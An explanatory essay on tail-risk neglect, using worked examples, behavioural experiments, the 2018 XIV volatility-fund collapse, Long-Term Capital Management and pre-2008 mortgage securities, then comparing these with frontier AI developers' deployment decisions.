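# Tail-risk neglect in organisations racing to deploy frontier AI

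## What it means to neglect a rare, very large loss

Tail-risk neglect means acting as if a rare, very large loss were smaller or less likely than the available evidence implies. A tail risk is a loss that is unlikely in any one period but large enough to outweigh many periods of gain. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a graph of possible outcomes. Economists, psychologists and accident investigators have studied the pattern in investment funds, banks and spaceflight. Critics now see it in the deployment decisions of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Deployment means putting a model to use, either by public release or inside the company that built it. Others deny that these companies neglect the risk. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as neglect, because an organisation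 can know the odds and still neglect a tail risk.

### A worked example

A business with a 97% chance each year of earning $8 million and a 3% chance of losing $400 million has an expected loss of $4.24 million a year (0.97 × 8 − 0.03 × 400 = −4.24). Nobody who knew those odds and had to bear the whole loss would run it for the money. Yet about 74% of such businesses (0.97¹⁰) would make a profit every year for ten years, and their managers would look skilled. Funds that sold protection against market swings earned their income in much this way until the crash of February 2018.

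If the owners can lose at most 50, their own expected result becomes 0.97 × 8 − 0.03 × 50, or +6.26 a year. Creditors, customers or the public absorb the other 350, at an expected cost to them of 10.50 a year, so the combined expected result is still −4.24. The owners have a positive expected result at any cap below about 259.

The same business can attract people for three different reasons. The first is mistaken belief. Owners who put the chance of disaster at 1% instead of 3% will calculate a gain of 3.92 a year and go ahead in good faith. Ten years without a disaster will hardly correct them, since someone who began evenly split between the two figures would then favour 1% by only 55 to 45. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2010), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, built a model of financial crises around investors who make this kind of error. The second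 reason is that most of the loss falls on others, as it does when the owners' share is capped at 50. The third is pressure from rivals. Owners who know the odds and would pay the full 400 may still carry on if stopping would hand their customers to a competitor, because they are then comparing the gamble with what they would lose by falling behind, rather than with zero.

The remedy depends on why an organisation neglects the loss. Better information can correct a mistaken belief about the risk, but it won't change the decisions of owners who already know the odds and find them favourable.

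### When the loss falls on someone else

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. This common rule is useful, since few people would buy shares if doing so put their homes at risk. But it also means that a company can do more harm than its owners have to pay for.

A company or person is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, which gives it too little reason to prevent that harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the consequences. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even if the plant should not be built at all, because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million. For the same reason,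 it may spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem. The person with $30,000 can rationally refuse full cover for $100,000, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for liability they could never have paid themselves. The incentive to take care also depends partly on the legal rule. Strict liability makes injurers pay however careful they were, whereas a negligence rule exempts those who took proper care. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives the stronger incentive, because care then removes the liability altogether instead of only making it less likely.

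Large companies can be judgment-proof too, though for a firm with substantial assets the problem arises only with very large catastrophes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes this point and reports strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental damage. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, which is worth remembering when the argument turns to remedies.)

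Two further terms describe what people do once somebody else stands behind them. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Risk-shifting is taking gambles whose gains go to owners and whose losses fall on creditors, taxpayers or the public. Both appear if the worked example gains a safety measure that costs 3 every year and cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%:

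| Expected result per year | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's gains and losses together | −4.24 | +0.92 |
| Owners only, with their loss capped at 50 | +6.26 | +4.42 |

The measure turns a harmful business into a mildly worthwhile one, but the owners will decline it because it costs them 3 and saves them much less, which is a case of moral hazard. The same owners would also choose the unprotected gamble, worth 6.26 to them, over a perfectly safe business earning 5 a year, which is known as risk-shifting.

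The party that backs the owners may not have agreed to do so. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without relief, and they often charge nothing in advance for that protection. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". Similar carelessness arises inside firms, where managers hold a post for a few years and investors watch quarterly earnings. A manager who ran the example business for five years would have an 86% chance of leaving before anything went wrong.

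However, a company that fails loses its future profits as well as its present assets, so owners who expect large profits have good reason to keep it alive. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled this survival motive, and on Trout's account of their work it can either increase or reduce care. Where an accident is the main threat to the company, its owners may take even more care than efficiency requires. Where weak profits are the main threat, they take less care than the company's limited assets alone would predict. Competition can therefore worsen the effects of judgment-proofness by making failure from lost sales seem more pressing than failure from an accident.

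### Learning the odds from experience

Mistaken belief needs more explaining, because the best-known finding in the psychology of risk suggests that people will be too cautious about tail risks. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued in *Prospect Theory* that people give low probabilities more weight than they deserve, which may help to explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling. Given a hypothetical choice between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, most of their participants took the certain loss.

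Those participants could read the odds, but Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, studied people who could not. Over 400 rounds, participants chose between two buttons on a screen, learning about each only from what it paid. In one version, one button always paid 3, while the other paid 4 80% of the time and otherwise nothing. On average, 63% chose the risky button. When Kahneman and Tversky described an equivalent choice in words, only 20% chose the risky option.

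*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether the difference remained when people made only one choice instead of repeated ones. Of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, half read a description of each gamble. The other half could sample its outcomes by pressing buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, before making a single choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

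Chance differences in what the samplers saw explain much of this. Twelve of the 25 saw the big loss less often than its true probability would predict, and all twelve gambled. Of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as predicted, six gambled. The groups were small, and 32 points was worth 64 cents, but the difference went in the same direction in all six of the study's problems and was statistically significant in five.

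Samples this short usually under-represent rare events. The students stopped after a median of 15 draws across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (Erev, 2024) shows that if an event has probability p, most samples of size k will miss it entirely when k is smaller than log(0.5) ÷ log(1 − p). For a 1-in-20 event, the limit is 13 draws. For the business with a 3% chance of disaster each year, it is 22 years, which is longer than most executives stay in a job.

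Students also gave more weight to their recent draws, which were unlikely to include a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

Researchers disagree about how much of this neglect comes from psychology and how much from poor sampling. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error accounts for the discrepancy, because people respond sensibly to what they saw but saw too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the underweighting persists even when people see every outcome at its true frequency. The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people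 and partly supports both views. Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience, and in 36% of trials people had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. But a gap remained even with almost no sampling error.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the options people choose between. Wulff and colleagues put the average gap between readers and samplers at about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap rose to about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certainty, and in those choices it grew as the event became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap was much smaller, and on one measure it almost vanished. This makes it harder to apply the finding directly to competing firms, for whom holding back is often a gamble as well.

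Putting the odds in writing may not protect an organisation for long either. Erev describes an experiment in which people saw the odds and, after a few rounds, the results as well. They chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. Before any feedback, 49% gambled; after five rounds with feedback, 65% did. Erev suggests that people come to behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me". If organisations behave at all like this, a risk estimate approved in the first year of a project will carry less weight in the fourth, even though nobody has revised it.

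People's habit of overweighting stated odds becomes unreliable when the odds are very small. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended the original theory, and Trout takes from it that people either round a very small probability down to zero or greatly exaggerate it. One board might therefore ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance while another treats it as its main concern.

All of these experiments tested individuals, mostly with trivial stakes and without the committees, records and risk officers that companies have. Trout cites research on managers that finds similar biases inside firms. The one exception, which is relevant to any new technology, is that older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle tail risks better.

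### Telling neglect from bad luck

Whether a company has had a disaster does not settle whether it neglected the risk. If the loss in the worked example were 100 instead of 400, the expected result would be +4.76 a year, a sound business even for owners who would pay the whole loss themselves. About 26% of such businesses would still have at least one bad year in their first ten, and an investigator would then find that the company had known of the danger and carried on. With a loss of 400, running the business is reckless, yet 74% of such businesses would have no bad year in their first ten, so an investigator would have nothing to look into.

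The judgment therefore has to rest on what people could have known beforehand. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the whole harm the accident would do, including any part the owners would not pay. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L. For the safety measure that costs 3, the sum with a loss of 400 is 3 + 0.01 × 400 = 7 with the measure and 0.03 × 400 = 12 without it, so declining the measure is neglect. With a loss of 100, the sums are 4 and 3, so declining it is reasonable. Both conclusions hold whether or not an accident later happens.

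People usually disagree about p, but sometimes the disagreement matters little. A measure that costs 3 and removes two-thirds of the risk of losing 400 is worth buying for anyone who puts that risk above about 1.1%. People who disagree over whether the risk is 2% or 5% can still agree that a company which refused the measure was neglecting it. Neglect is harder to judge when honest estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Frontier AI is probably such a case, because Trout finds little consensus among experts about how likely these systems are to cause a major catastrophe.

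## Funds that sold protection against market swings, and the crash of February 2018

Traders publicly price some tail risks every day, which makes it easier to check afterwards whether anyone neglected them. XIV, an investment that bet against market swings, is one of the clearest cases. It had grown to about $1.9 billion by early 2018, then lost more than 90% of its value in one day, much of that in fifteen minutes.

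### A bet on calm markets

The VIX measures how much investors expect the S&P 500, an index of large American stocks, to swing over the coming month. It is calculated from the prices of options on the S&P 500, which many people buy as insurance against a fall, so the VIX rises when that insurance becomes more expensive. A VIX of 17 implies a typical move of about 5% over the month, and a VIX of 37 implies about 11%.

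Investors can't buy the VIX itself, but they can trade VIX futures, contracts that pay according to the VIX's level on a set date. These futures usually cost more than the VIX level that can reasonably be expected on that date, because shareholders will pay extra for something that gains value when shares fall. Cheng (2019) studied this extra payment in *The VIX Premium*. Anyone who sells the futures takes a short-volatility position, which collects the extra payment as a small, steady income in calm markets but loses heavily when prices move sharply.

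XIV offered that trade to anyone with a brokerage account. It was an exchange-traded note, a debt of the bank Credit Suisse that people could buy and sell like a share. Each day its value moved by the same percentage as an index of short-dated VIX futures, but in the opposite direction, so a 2% fall in the index meant a 2% gain for the note. Its value mostly rose from 2010 to early 2018, with sharp temporary drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016.

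Credit Suisse warned buyers in the prospectus that the notes' long-term expected value was zero and that the notes were meant for investors who managed their portfolios daily. Many people still used such products to bet long-term on calm markets.

### The afternoon of 5 February

The fullest account of the day is *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on a lawsuit brought by XIV investors. The judges had to take the investors' allegations as true at that stage, so the claims below about Credit Suisse's own trading remain allegations. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes a similar sequence of events using market data.

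Shares had already fallen on Friday 2 February, and on Monday the S&P 500 lost another 4.1%. *What Just Happened In The Volatility ETPs?* (McMillan, 2018) reports that the VIX rose from 17.31 to 37.32. By the 4 p.m. stock market close, the calculated value of one XIV note had dropped from $108.37 to $72.59. The last trade before the close was at $99, so some buyers had not caught up with the drop.

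Professional traders knew that XIV and similar funds would have to buy VIX futures before 4:15, and from about 3:30 there were signs that some were bidding up the price in anticipation. At 4:08, traders exchanged 115,862 contracts in one minute, roughly a quarter of the whole market. The investors allege that Credit Suisse alone bought more than 105,000 in the fifteen minutes after the close. By 4:09 a note was worth about $20, and by 4:15 just over $4, which was 96% below its value at the previous day's close. (BIS put the fall at 84%.)

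The terms of the notes allowed Credit Suisse to end them if their value fell 80% or more from the previous day's close. Credit Suisse announced the next day that it would do so, and later paid holders $5.99 a note. Investors lost about $1.8 billion.

Some investors bought XIV during the collapse. For an hour after 4:09, the published estimate of its value stayed at around $24 to $27, and investors spent more than $700 million on notes at prices based on that estimate. In Bloomberg's *The Day The Vix Doubled*, a collection of traders' memories, the Wells Fargo strategist Pravit Chintawongvanich recalled that after-hours buyers were sure the VIX would come back down, as it always had. They were right, and would have made money by selling VIX futures directly, but XIV ended before its holders could benefit from any recovery.

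### How the funds' own buying raised the price

The fall in share prices explains only part of the move. The investors calculated that a 4% drop in the S&P 500 should have raised the price of VIX futures by 15 to 25%, but the futures price rose by nearly 100%. In *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, a Bank of England staff article, Maizels (2018) pointed out that measures of interest-rate and currency volatility moved much less that day. Most of the gap between the expected and actual rise in VIX futures comes from the arithmetic of any fund that promises a fixed multiple of each day's market move.

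Call the multiple L and the fund's assets A. The fund starts the day with futures worth LA, where a negative number means that it has sold them. If the futures price then changes by r, the position is worth LA(1 + r) and the fund's assets are A(1 + Lr). To keep its promise for the next day, the fund needs a position of LA(1 + Lr), so it must trade the difference:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1)rA

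For a fund like XIV, L is −1 and the formula gives 2rA. Suppose the fund has assets of 100 and has sold futures worth 100. If the price rises by 20%, those futures are worth 120 and the fund's assets fall to 80. It now needs a short position of only 80, so it must buy 40. A fund that starts with the same assets but promises twice the daily gain on VIX futures (L = 2) must also buy 40, because its position has grown from 200 to 240 while its assets have grown to 140, which requires a position of 280. Funds that bet against volatility and funds that made doubled bets on it therefore had to buy at the same time.

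That buying pushes the price up further, which forces the funds to buy more. Imagine that the price would have risen by 20% anyway, and that every 10 of purchases adds one percentage point. The total rise then satisfies r = 0.20 + 0.001 × 2Ar, and the result depends on how large the inverse fund has become:

| Fund's assets before the shock | Total rise in futures price | Share of assets the fund loses |
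|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 200 | 33% | 33% |
| 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% |

Real markets are less tidy, because other traders sell when prices look too high. But the table shows why a fund's past success can make it more dangerous. The same bad day that costs a small fund a quarter of its money would wipe out a fund four times as large.

Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen reached a similar conclusion about the real funds in *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* (2021). According to the CFA Institute's summary, the collapse came from this rebalancing combined with a concentrated market, in which exchange-traded products held a large share of VIX futures. Augustin and colleagues suggest that issuers should publish their market shares so that investors and regulators can see concentration building up. XIV was still adding to that concentration in the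 week before the crash. On 29 January Credit Suisse offered another 16.3 million notes on top of the 10.8 million outstanding, and it sold at least 4.2 million of them by 2 February.

XIV's main competitor, SVXY, survived and cut its multiple from −1 to −0.5. By the formula, a fund with assets of 100 would then have to buy 15 instead of 40 after a 20% rise. However, a newer fund, SVIX, again offers the full inverse exposure, according to ETF Central.

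### Who could have known

Several specialists had warned about XIV, including Chris Cole of Artemis Capital in 2015 and 2017 and McMillan in September 2017. Yet Benn Eifert, who ran a volatility fund, told Bloomberg that even half an hour before the close it was not obvious that the notes would collapse. People could see that XIV was fragile but could not say when it would collapse, and anyone who heeded the 2015 warning and stayed out missed large gains in 2017.

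Many buyers seem to have misunderstood what they owned, despite the warnings in the prospectus. Seth Golden, a former Target manager who had become known for trading volatility, recalled that ordinary investors did not understand that the notes could be terminated, and that many knew nothing of the rebalancing. XIV had also recovered from all three of its earlier drops, so investors who relied on its price chart would have learned to buy after a fall.

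Credit Suisse, by contrast, knew the risk and left it with its customers, if the investors' account is right. They allege that its senior risk committee, which included the chief executive, received reports after each of the three drops showing that the bank's own hedging had made them worse. In July 2016 the bank responded by seeking other ways to protect itself, and it then sold millions more notes. The investors estimate that it made between $475 million and $542 million when it redeemed them. Credit Suisse replied that it had hedged openly to manage its risk, and no court has decided which account is true. The Second Circuit allowed the manipulation claim to go ahead in 2021. In February 2025 a judge let the investors sue as a class, according to their lawyers at Cohen Milstein.

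### Why a good track record says little

XIV followed a published rule, but a hedge fund (a private, lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions) can take the same kind of gamble without telling its investors. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and showed how good its results would have looked by testing its strategy on real market prices from 1992 to 1999.

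Over 96 months, the imaginary fund would have turned $10 million into about $282 million. It would have returned an average of 3.7% a month, compared with 1.4% for the S&P 500, and lost money in only 6 months, compared with 36 for the index. Its Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return per unit of risk, would have been twice that of the index.

The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, in this case about 7% below its level when the option was sold. If it doesn't, the seller keeps the buyer's payment. The fund's eight years included no crash like that of October 1987, when American shares fell by about a fifth in a day. It came closest to failing in August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. But it gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. This was one of its best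 annual returns, so an investor looking only at the annual figures would have missed the danger.

Lo calculates that an investor would need 475 years of results to estimate a 5% yearly chance of an event to within about two percentage points either way. Seeing the fund's trades may not be enough either. In a second invented fund, the manager buys and sells ordinary shares in a pattern that produces the same gains and losses as selling a put option, and most readers would not recognise this from a list of the fund's holdings.

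Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2010 that, when managers have limited liability, no fee contract based on returns alone can reliably attract skilled managers while deterring unskilled ones. Noe and Young (2012) explain why in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*. A manager with no skill can take a fair bet that turns 100 into 108 with a probability of 100/108, or 92.6%, and loses everything with a probability of 7.4%. He can therefore match the record of a skilled manager who beats the market by 8% a year until he loses a bet. An investor who initially thought skill and luck equally likely would need about 38 years of such results to be 95% sure the manager was skilled.

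Any fee that rewards the skilled manager's record also rewards the imitator until he fails, and investors cannot then take back more than he has. Delaying the bonus makes little difference. In Noe and Young's example, a trader gets 20% of the amount by which he beats the market, and he beats it by 5% a year by running a 5% annual risk of ruin. If his bank pays him only after five years, he has a 77% chance of collecting a bonus of a little over 5.5% of the fund. His expected bonus is therefore about 4.3% of the fund, almost exactly the same as with yearly bonuses.

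Noe and Young conclude that only severe personal penalties would work. But *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* proposes long-term contracts that can deter hidden gambles, at least in the paper's model, by moving the manager's payment dates according to cumulative performance. The two results are compatible, because a contract may discourage a skilled manager from gambling even if it cannot screen out every imitator.

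### Long-Term Capital Management

*Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that the fund began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of its own capital. It borrowed many times that amount to bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. These bets usually paid a little and seemed largely independent of one another. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, investors everywhere rushed into the safest assets, and the bets lost money at the same time.

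Lo gives a simple model of why the data don't reveal this kind of risk in advance. In it, two investments have nothing in common except a shock that arrives in one month out of a thousand and has ten times the variance of their ordinary movements. Their measured correlation over a long period would be about 1%, so holding both would look like safe diversification, but during the shock the correlation would be about 91%.

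James Leach, who chaired a 1999 House of Representatives hearing on Long-Term Capital Management, said that keeping the fund solvent took an extraordinary intervention by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a group of 14 banks. In *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets treated excessive borrowing as the main policy problem, because it can spread one institution's trouble to others. XIV's holders, however, owed nothing to its lenders and could lose only what they had paid. Before 2008, banks and mortgage investors repeated the more dangerous approach, with heavy borrowing, on a far larger scale.

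### Fair pay or neglect?

Selling protection against a crash can be a sensible business. Whoever takes on the risk that shareholders want to get rid of can reasonably charge more than the average loss, because the loss comes when most other investments are falling too. Lo points out that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, sell cover against catastrophes in this way. They study the likely losses and keep capital ready to pay for them. On this view, XIV's holders were paid fairly for a known risk and then took the loss.

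One check is to see what sellers earn on average, crashes included. *The decline of the variance risk premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) found that people who sold options on share indexes used to earn much more than their exposure to the market could explain. Over the past 15 years, a period that includes February 2018, that extra return has been indistinguishable from zero. Dew-Becker and Giglio also built synthetic options to estimate what ordinary shareholders would pay for protection, and found no sign in 100 years that shareholders demanded high compensation for falling markets. They attribute the earlier extra return to the limits of the dealers who stood between buyers and sellers. If they are right, its disappearance may reflect fair pricing rather than too many sellers crowding in and no longer charging for the danger.

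Cheng found that the premium in VIX futures tended to fall or stay flat when risk rose, although it should rise if sellers charge for risk. A low premium did predict poor returns for sellers, so measurement error does not explain the finding. Cheng (2020) found the same slow reaction early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and showed that a trader who adjusted to the premium did better than one who always sold, which had been XIV's strategy.

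However, Cheng suggests that demand for protection often falls as risk rises, which would lower its price even if no seller neglected the danger. That might excuse a seller who kept enough capital to survive a crash, as a reinsurer would. It is a weaker excuse for people who held XIV for years despite the prospectus, since, as Eifert observed, the product reinvested all its gains in the same bet.

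### How AI deployment compares

A frontier developer also earns steady revenue from customers while running some risk of a rare and very large loss. If that risk is real, a run of safe releases reveals as little about it as the 90 months in which Lo's imaginary fund did not lose money revealed about the fund's risk.

The differences mostly make the AI case harder to judge. There is no equivalent of VIX futures for an AI catastrophe, and an AI company's share price is at best an indirect substitute, so nobody can run Cheng's test of whether the pay for bearing a risk rises with the risk. Share prices have a long history of crashes, whereas there is no past AI catastrophe from which to estimate the odds. Lo's 475 years of data would be useful only if those odds stayed the same from one model to the next. XIV's holders could lose no more than they had invested, but a serious AI accident could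 injure people who had never bought the developer's shares or used its products.

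## Banks and mortgage risk before 2008

In the years before 2008, banks sold trillions of dollars of securities backed by American mortgages and other loans. Buyers and sellers treated the top-rated ones as nearly riskless, until losses on them spread through the financial system and helped cause that year's crisis. Economists still disagree about whether the bankers failed to see the danger or had too little reason to care about it. The answer matters in practice because a penalty can deter only people who think they might incur it.

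### How risky mortgages became safe-looking securities

In the early 2000s, investors wanted more safe bonds than they could find. Gennaioli and colleagues trace the shortage partly to sharp reductions in US government debt under President Clinton and partly to foreign demand for safe American assets. Banks responded by pooling mortgages and dividing the borrowers' payments into slices, called tranches. The junior slices took the first losses, so the senior ones would lose money only if many borrowers defaulted together. Rating agencies gave the senior slices their highest grade, AAA, and investors bought them as substitutes for government bonds.

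The safety of a senior slice depends on how likely mortgages are to default together. For example, a senior slice backed by two mortgages might fail only if both default. If each has a 5% chance of default in ordinary conditions, independently of the other, the slice has a 0.25% chance of failing. In this example, there is also a 4% chance that house prices fall across the country, which would raise each mortgage's chance of default to 90%, again independently of the other. Someone who ignores the possibility of a crash would estimate the risk of a single mortgage at 5% instead of 8.4%, which is a moderate error, but would estimate the risk of the senior slice at 0.25% instead of 3.5%, which is too low by a factor of fourteen.

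Default rates had been low, and house prices had risen more or less continuously since the Second World War, which made the risk of a crash easy to forget. According to Gennaioli and colleagues, investors understood that prices could fall and that borrowers could default, but were surprised by how fast prices fell and how badly this damaged AAA-rated securities. The damage was especially severe for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which repackaged slices of other mortgage securities. The rating agencies' models had largely failed to account for this sensitivity to falling house prices.

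American International Group (AIG), a very large insurer, sold protection against losses on these securities through credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a security fails to pay. Much like XIV's holders, AIG earned a small, steady income in exchange for bearing the risk of a rare but very large loss. In August 2007, thirteen months before AIG needed a government rescue, Joseph Cassano of AIG Financial Products told investors that he could hardly imagine a reasonable situation in which AIG would lose even one dollar on its mortgage CDO contracts (quoted in Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*).

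Cassano may have believed this, but anyone speaking to investors has a reason to sound confident. Cheng and colleagues mention a growing suspicion that people at his level knew about the housing problems even if their chief executives did not.

### The neglected-risk model

In Gennaioli and colleagues' model, people ignore some scenarios entirely. A bank owns a risky asset that pays y_g if the economy grows, y_d if there is a downturn and y_r if there is a recession, with worse outcomes less likely. Investors want completely certain payments, so the bank issues claims that promise fixed payments from the asset. If each claim promises R, the bank can safely issue y_r/R of them, because it could then pay everyone even in a recession.

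The crucial assumption is that people consider only the two most likely outcomes, growth and a downturn, and not a recession. The bank therefore issues y_d/R claims, which everybody regards as safe, but this is (y_d − y_r)/R too many.

Suppose the asset pays 120 with a probability of 90%, 80 with a probability of 6%, and 40 in a recession, which has a probability of 4%. Each claim on the asset promises 1. A bank that remembers the risk of recession will issue 40 claims, while a bank that forgets it will issue 80. In a recession, holders of those 80 claims will receive half of what the bank promised.

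A small piece of bad news can then start a panic. Suppose a bank fails, and such failures happen 50% of the time before growth, 55% of the time before a downturn and 90% of the time before a recession. The chance of a recession rises only from 4% to 6.9%, but it now exceeds the 6.4% chance of a downturn, so people start to think about a recession for the first time. The average payment on a claim falls only from 0.98 to about 0.965. But investors who insist on certainty can now count on just 0.5, so the claim is worth half as much to them and they try to sell. The bank, which cares about the average, would buy the claims back for up to about 0.96 each, but if it has already spent the money it raised, the price can fall much further. The price of genuinely safe bonds rises.

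In the model by Gennaioli and colleagues, a crash happens even though nobody has borrowed money, because banks issued too many claims. Borrowing, which Long-Term Capital Management had done, would make the fall worse by forcing people to sell. Gennaioli and colleagues add that the result depends on people overlooking the worst outcome, and that misjudging the probabilities would not be enough.

They see the same sequence in earlier and later episodes. In the 1980s investment banks sold mortgage securities designed to withstand early repayment by homeowners, as long as repayments followed past patterns. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in the early 1990s, repayments rose to record levels and even the best-protected securities fell in price. In September 2008 a money market fund that investors had treated like a bank account lost money on Lehman Brothers debt, and investors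 withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from such funds.

*Neglected Risks*, a later paper by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, models investors who change their minds more slowly. They ignore the first few pieces of bad news because good times still seem typical, then revise their beliefs drastically once enough has built up.

The main version of the original model assumes that bankers overlook the same risk as their customers. But a banker who had considered the possibility of a recession might sell the same 80 claims without mentioning it. The large number of mortgage securities sold therefore can't show what bankers believed, and researchers have had to look for evidence in how bankers handled their own money.

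### What mortgage traders did with their own homes

Cheng and colleagues reasoned that people who expected a housing crash would try to protect their own homes from it. They selected 400 traders, vice-presidents and other mid-level managers in mortgage securities from the registration list for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in January 2006. Twelve of the managers worked for AIG. The researchers then used public records to trace the homes these managers bought and sold from 2000 to 2010, and did the same for 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

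The managers showed no sign of caution. The figures for 2005, near the peak of the boom, are typical:

| Transactions in 2005 per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

After adjustment for age and existing second homes, the difference in purchases was statistically significant between managers and analysts but not between managers and lawyers. Relative to the analysts, the managers were also bolder in Southern California than in New York, although California's boom was much larger.

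Their trading cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000 and never trading. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers at firms selling mortgage securities had the best chance to learn what was in them, yet they did 6 points worse than those at firms buying them.

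The evidence gives little support to the idea that the managers knew the risk and simply wanted to spend their bonuses. Average income among managers who bought homes was 37% higher in 2004–2006 than in 2000–2003, but the analysts' pay had gone up too. The managers also did not choose cheaper homes relative to their incomes, as people who expected the good years to end might have done. They did not pass the risk to their lenders either. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, much like the analysts, and showed little preference for states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

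This is good evidence that most of these managers did not expect a crash, but weaker evidence about whether they recognised a tail risk. Someone who puts the chance of a crash at 5% may still reasonably buy a second home, and may also sell mortgage securities knowing that others will bear most of the loss if the crash comes. The records also don't show whether managers bet against housing in other ways, although Cheng and colleagues note that such bets were difficult and expensive. Because the managers were unlikely to be subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records), their purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about subprime mortgages in particular.

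### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Chief executives had more to lose. Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined 95 American banks, including investment banks, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010). At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, and the median ratio of these holdings to annual pay was about eight. Over the next two years, the average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median lost $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares they already held, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no contracts that would have protected chief executives against a fall in the share price.

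Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks tended to do worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price. An increase of one standard deviation in that potential gain was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Cash bonuses and stock options, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no reliable connection with performance after the researchers controlled for other features of the bank. They conclude that the chief executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders, because executives who expected those risks to turn out badly would have sold their shares.

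But what benefits shareholders can harm everyone else. In the worked example, the cap on the owners' losses made a harmful gamble attractive to them. A bank chief whose wealth depends on the share price has a similar reason to take such a gamble, and to keep his shares while taking it. If the gamble fails, his loss does not prove that he misjudged the odds. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite research suggesting that closer alignment with shareholders could increase the danger to the financial system, since government deposit insurance absorbs part of a bank's losses. Either honest error or risk-shifting could therefore explain why the chiefs with the largest stakes did worst.

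### Shareholders who paid too much

Share prices help distinguish the two explanations. Limited liability can make a risky bank attractive to shareholders, but they will still pay less for its shares if they see that a crash has become more likely. Those who buy at the lower price should then earn higher returns on average, as compensation for the risk.

Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied bank lending and bank share returns in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. They measured the growth of bank lending relative to the size of the economy over the previous three years. Fast growth predicted more crashes in bank shares, yet lower average returns. When lending growth was higher than in 95% of a country's earlier record, the average log return on bank shares, relative to short-term interest rates, was −17.9% over the next two years and −37.3%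 over the next three. The broader pattern also holds for 1950 to 2003, which excludes both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

Shareholders are free to sell their bank shares during a lending boom. Baron and Xiong argue that a greater appetite for risk can't explain why shareholders kept shares that were likely to lose money on average, so they must have been too optimistic or must have neglected the danger. Risk-shifting doesn't explain it either, because shareholders who knew that their bank was gambling with other people's money would still have refused to overpay for its shares.

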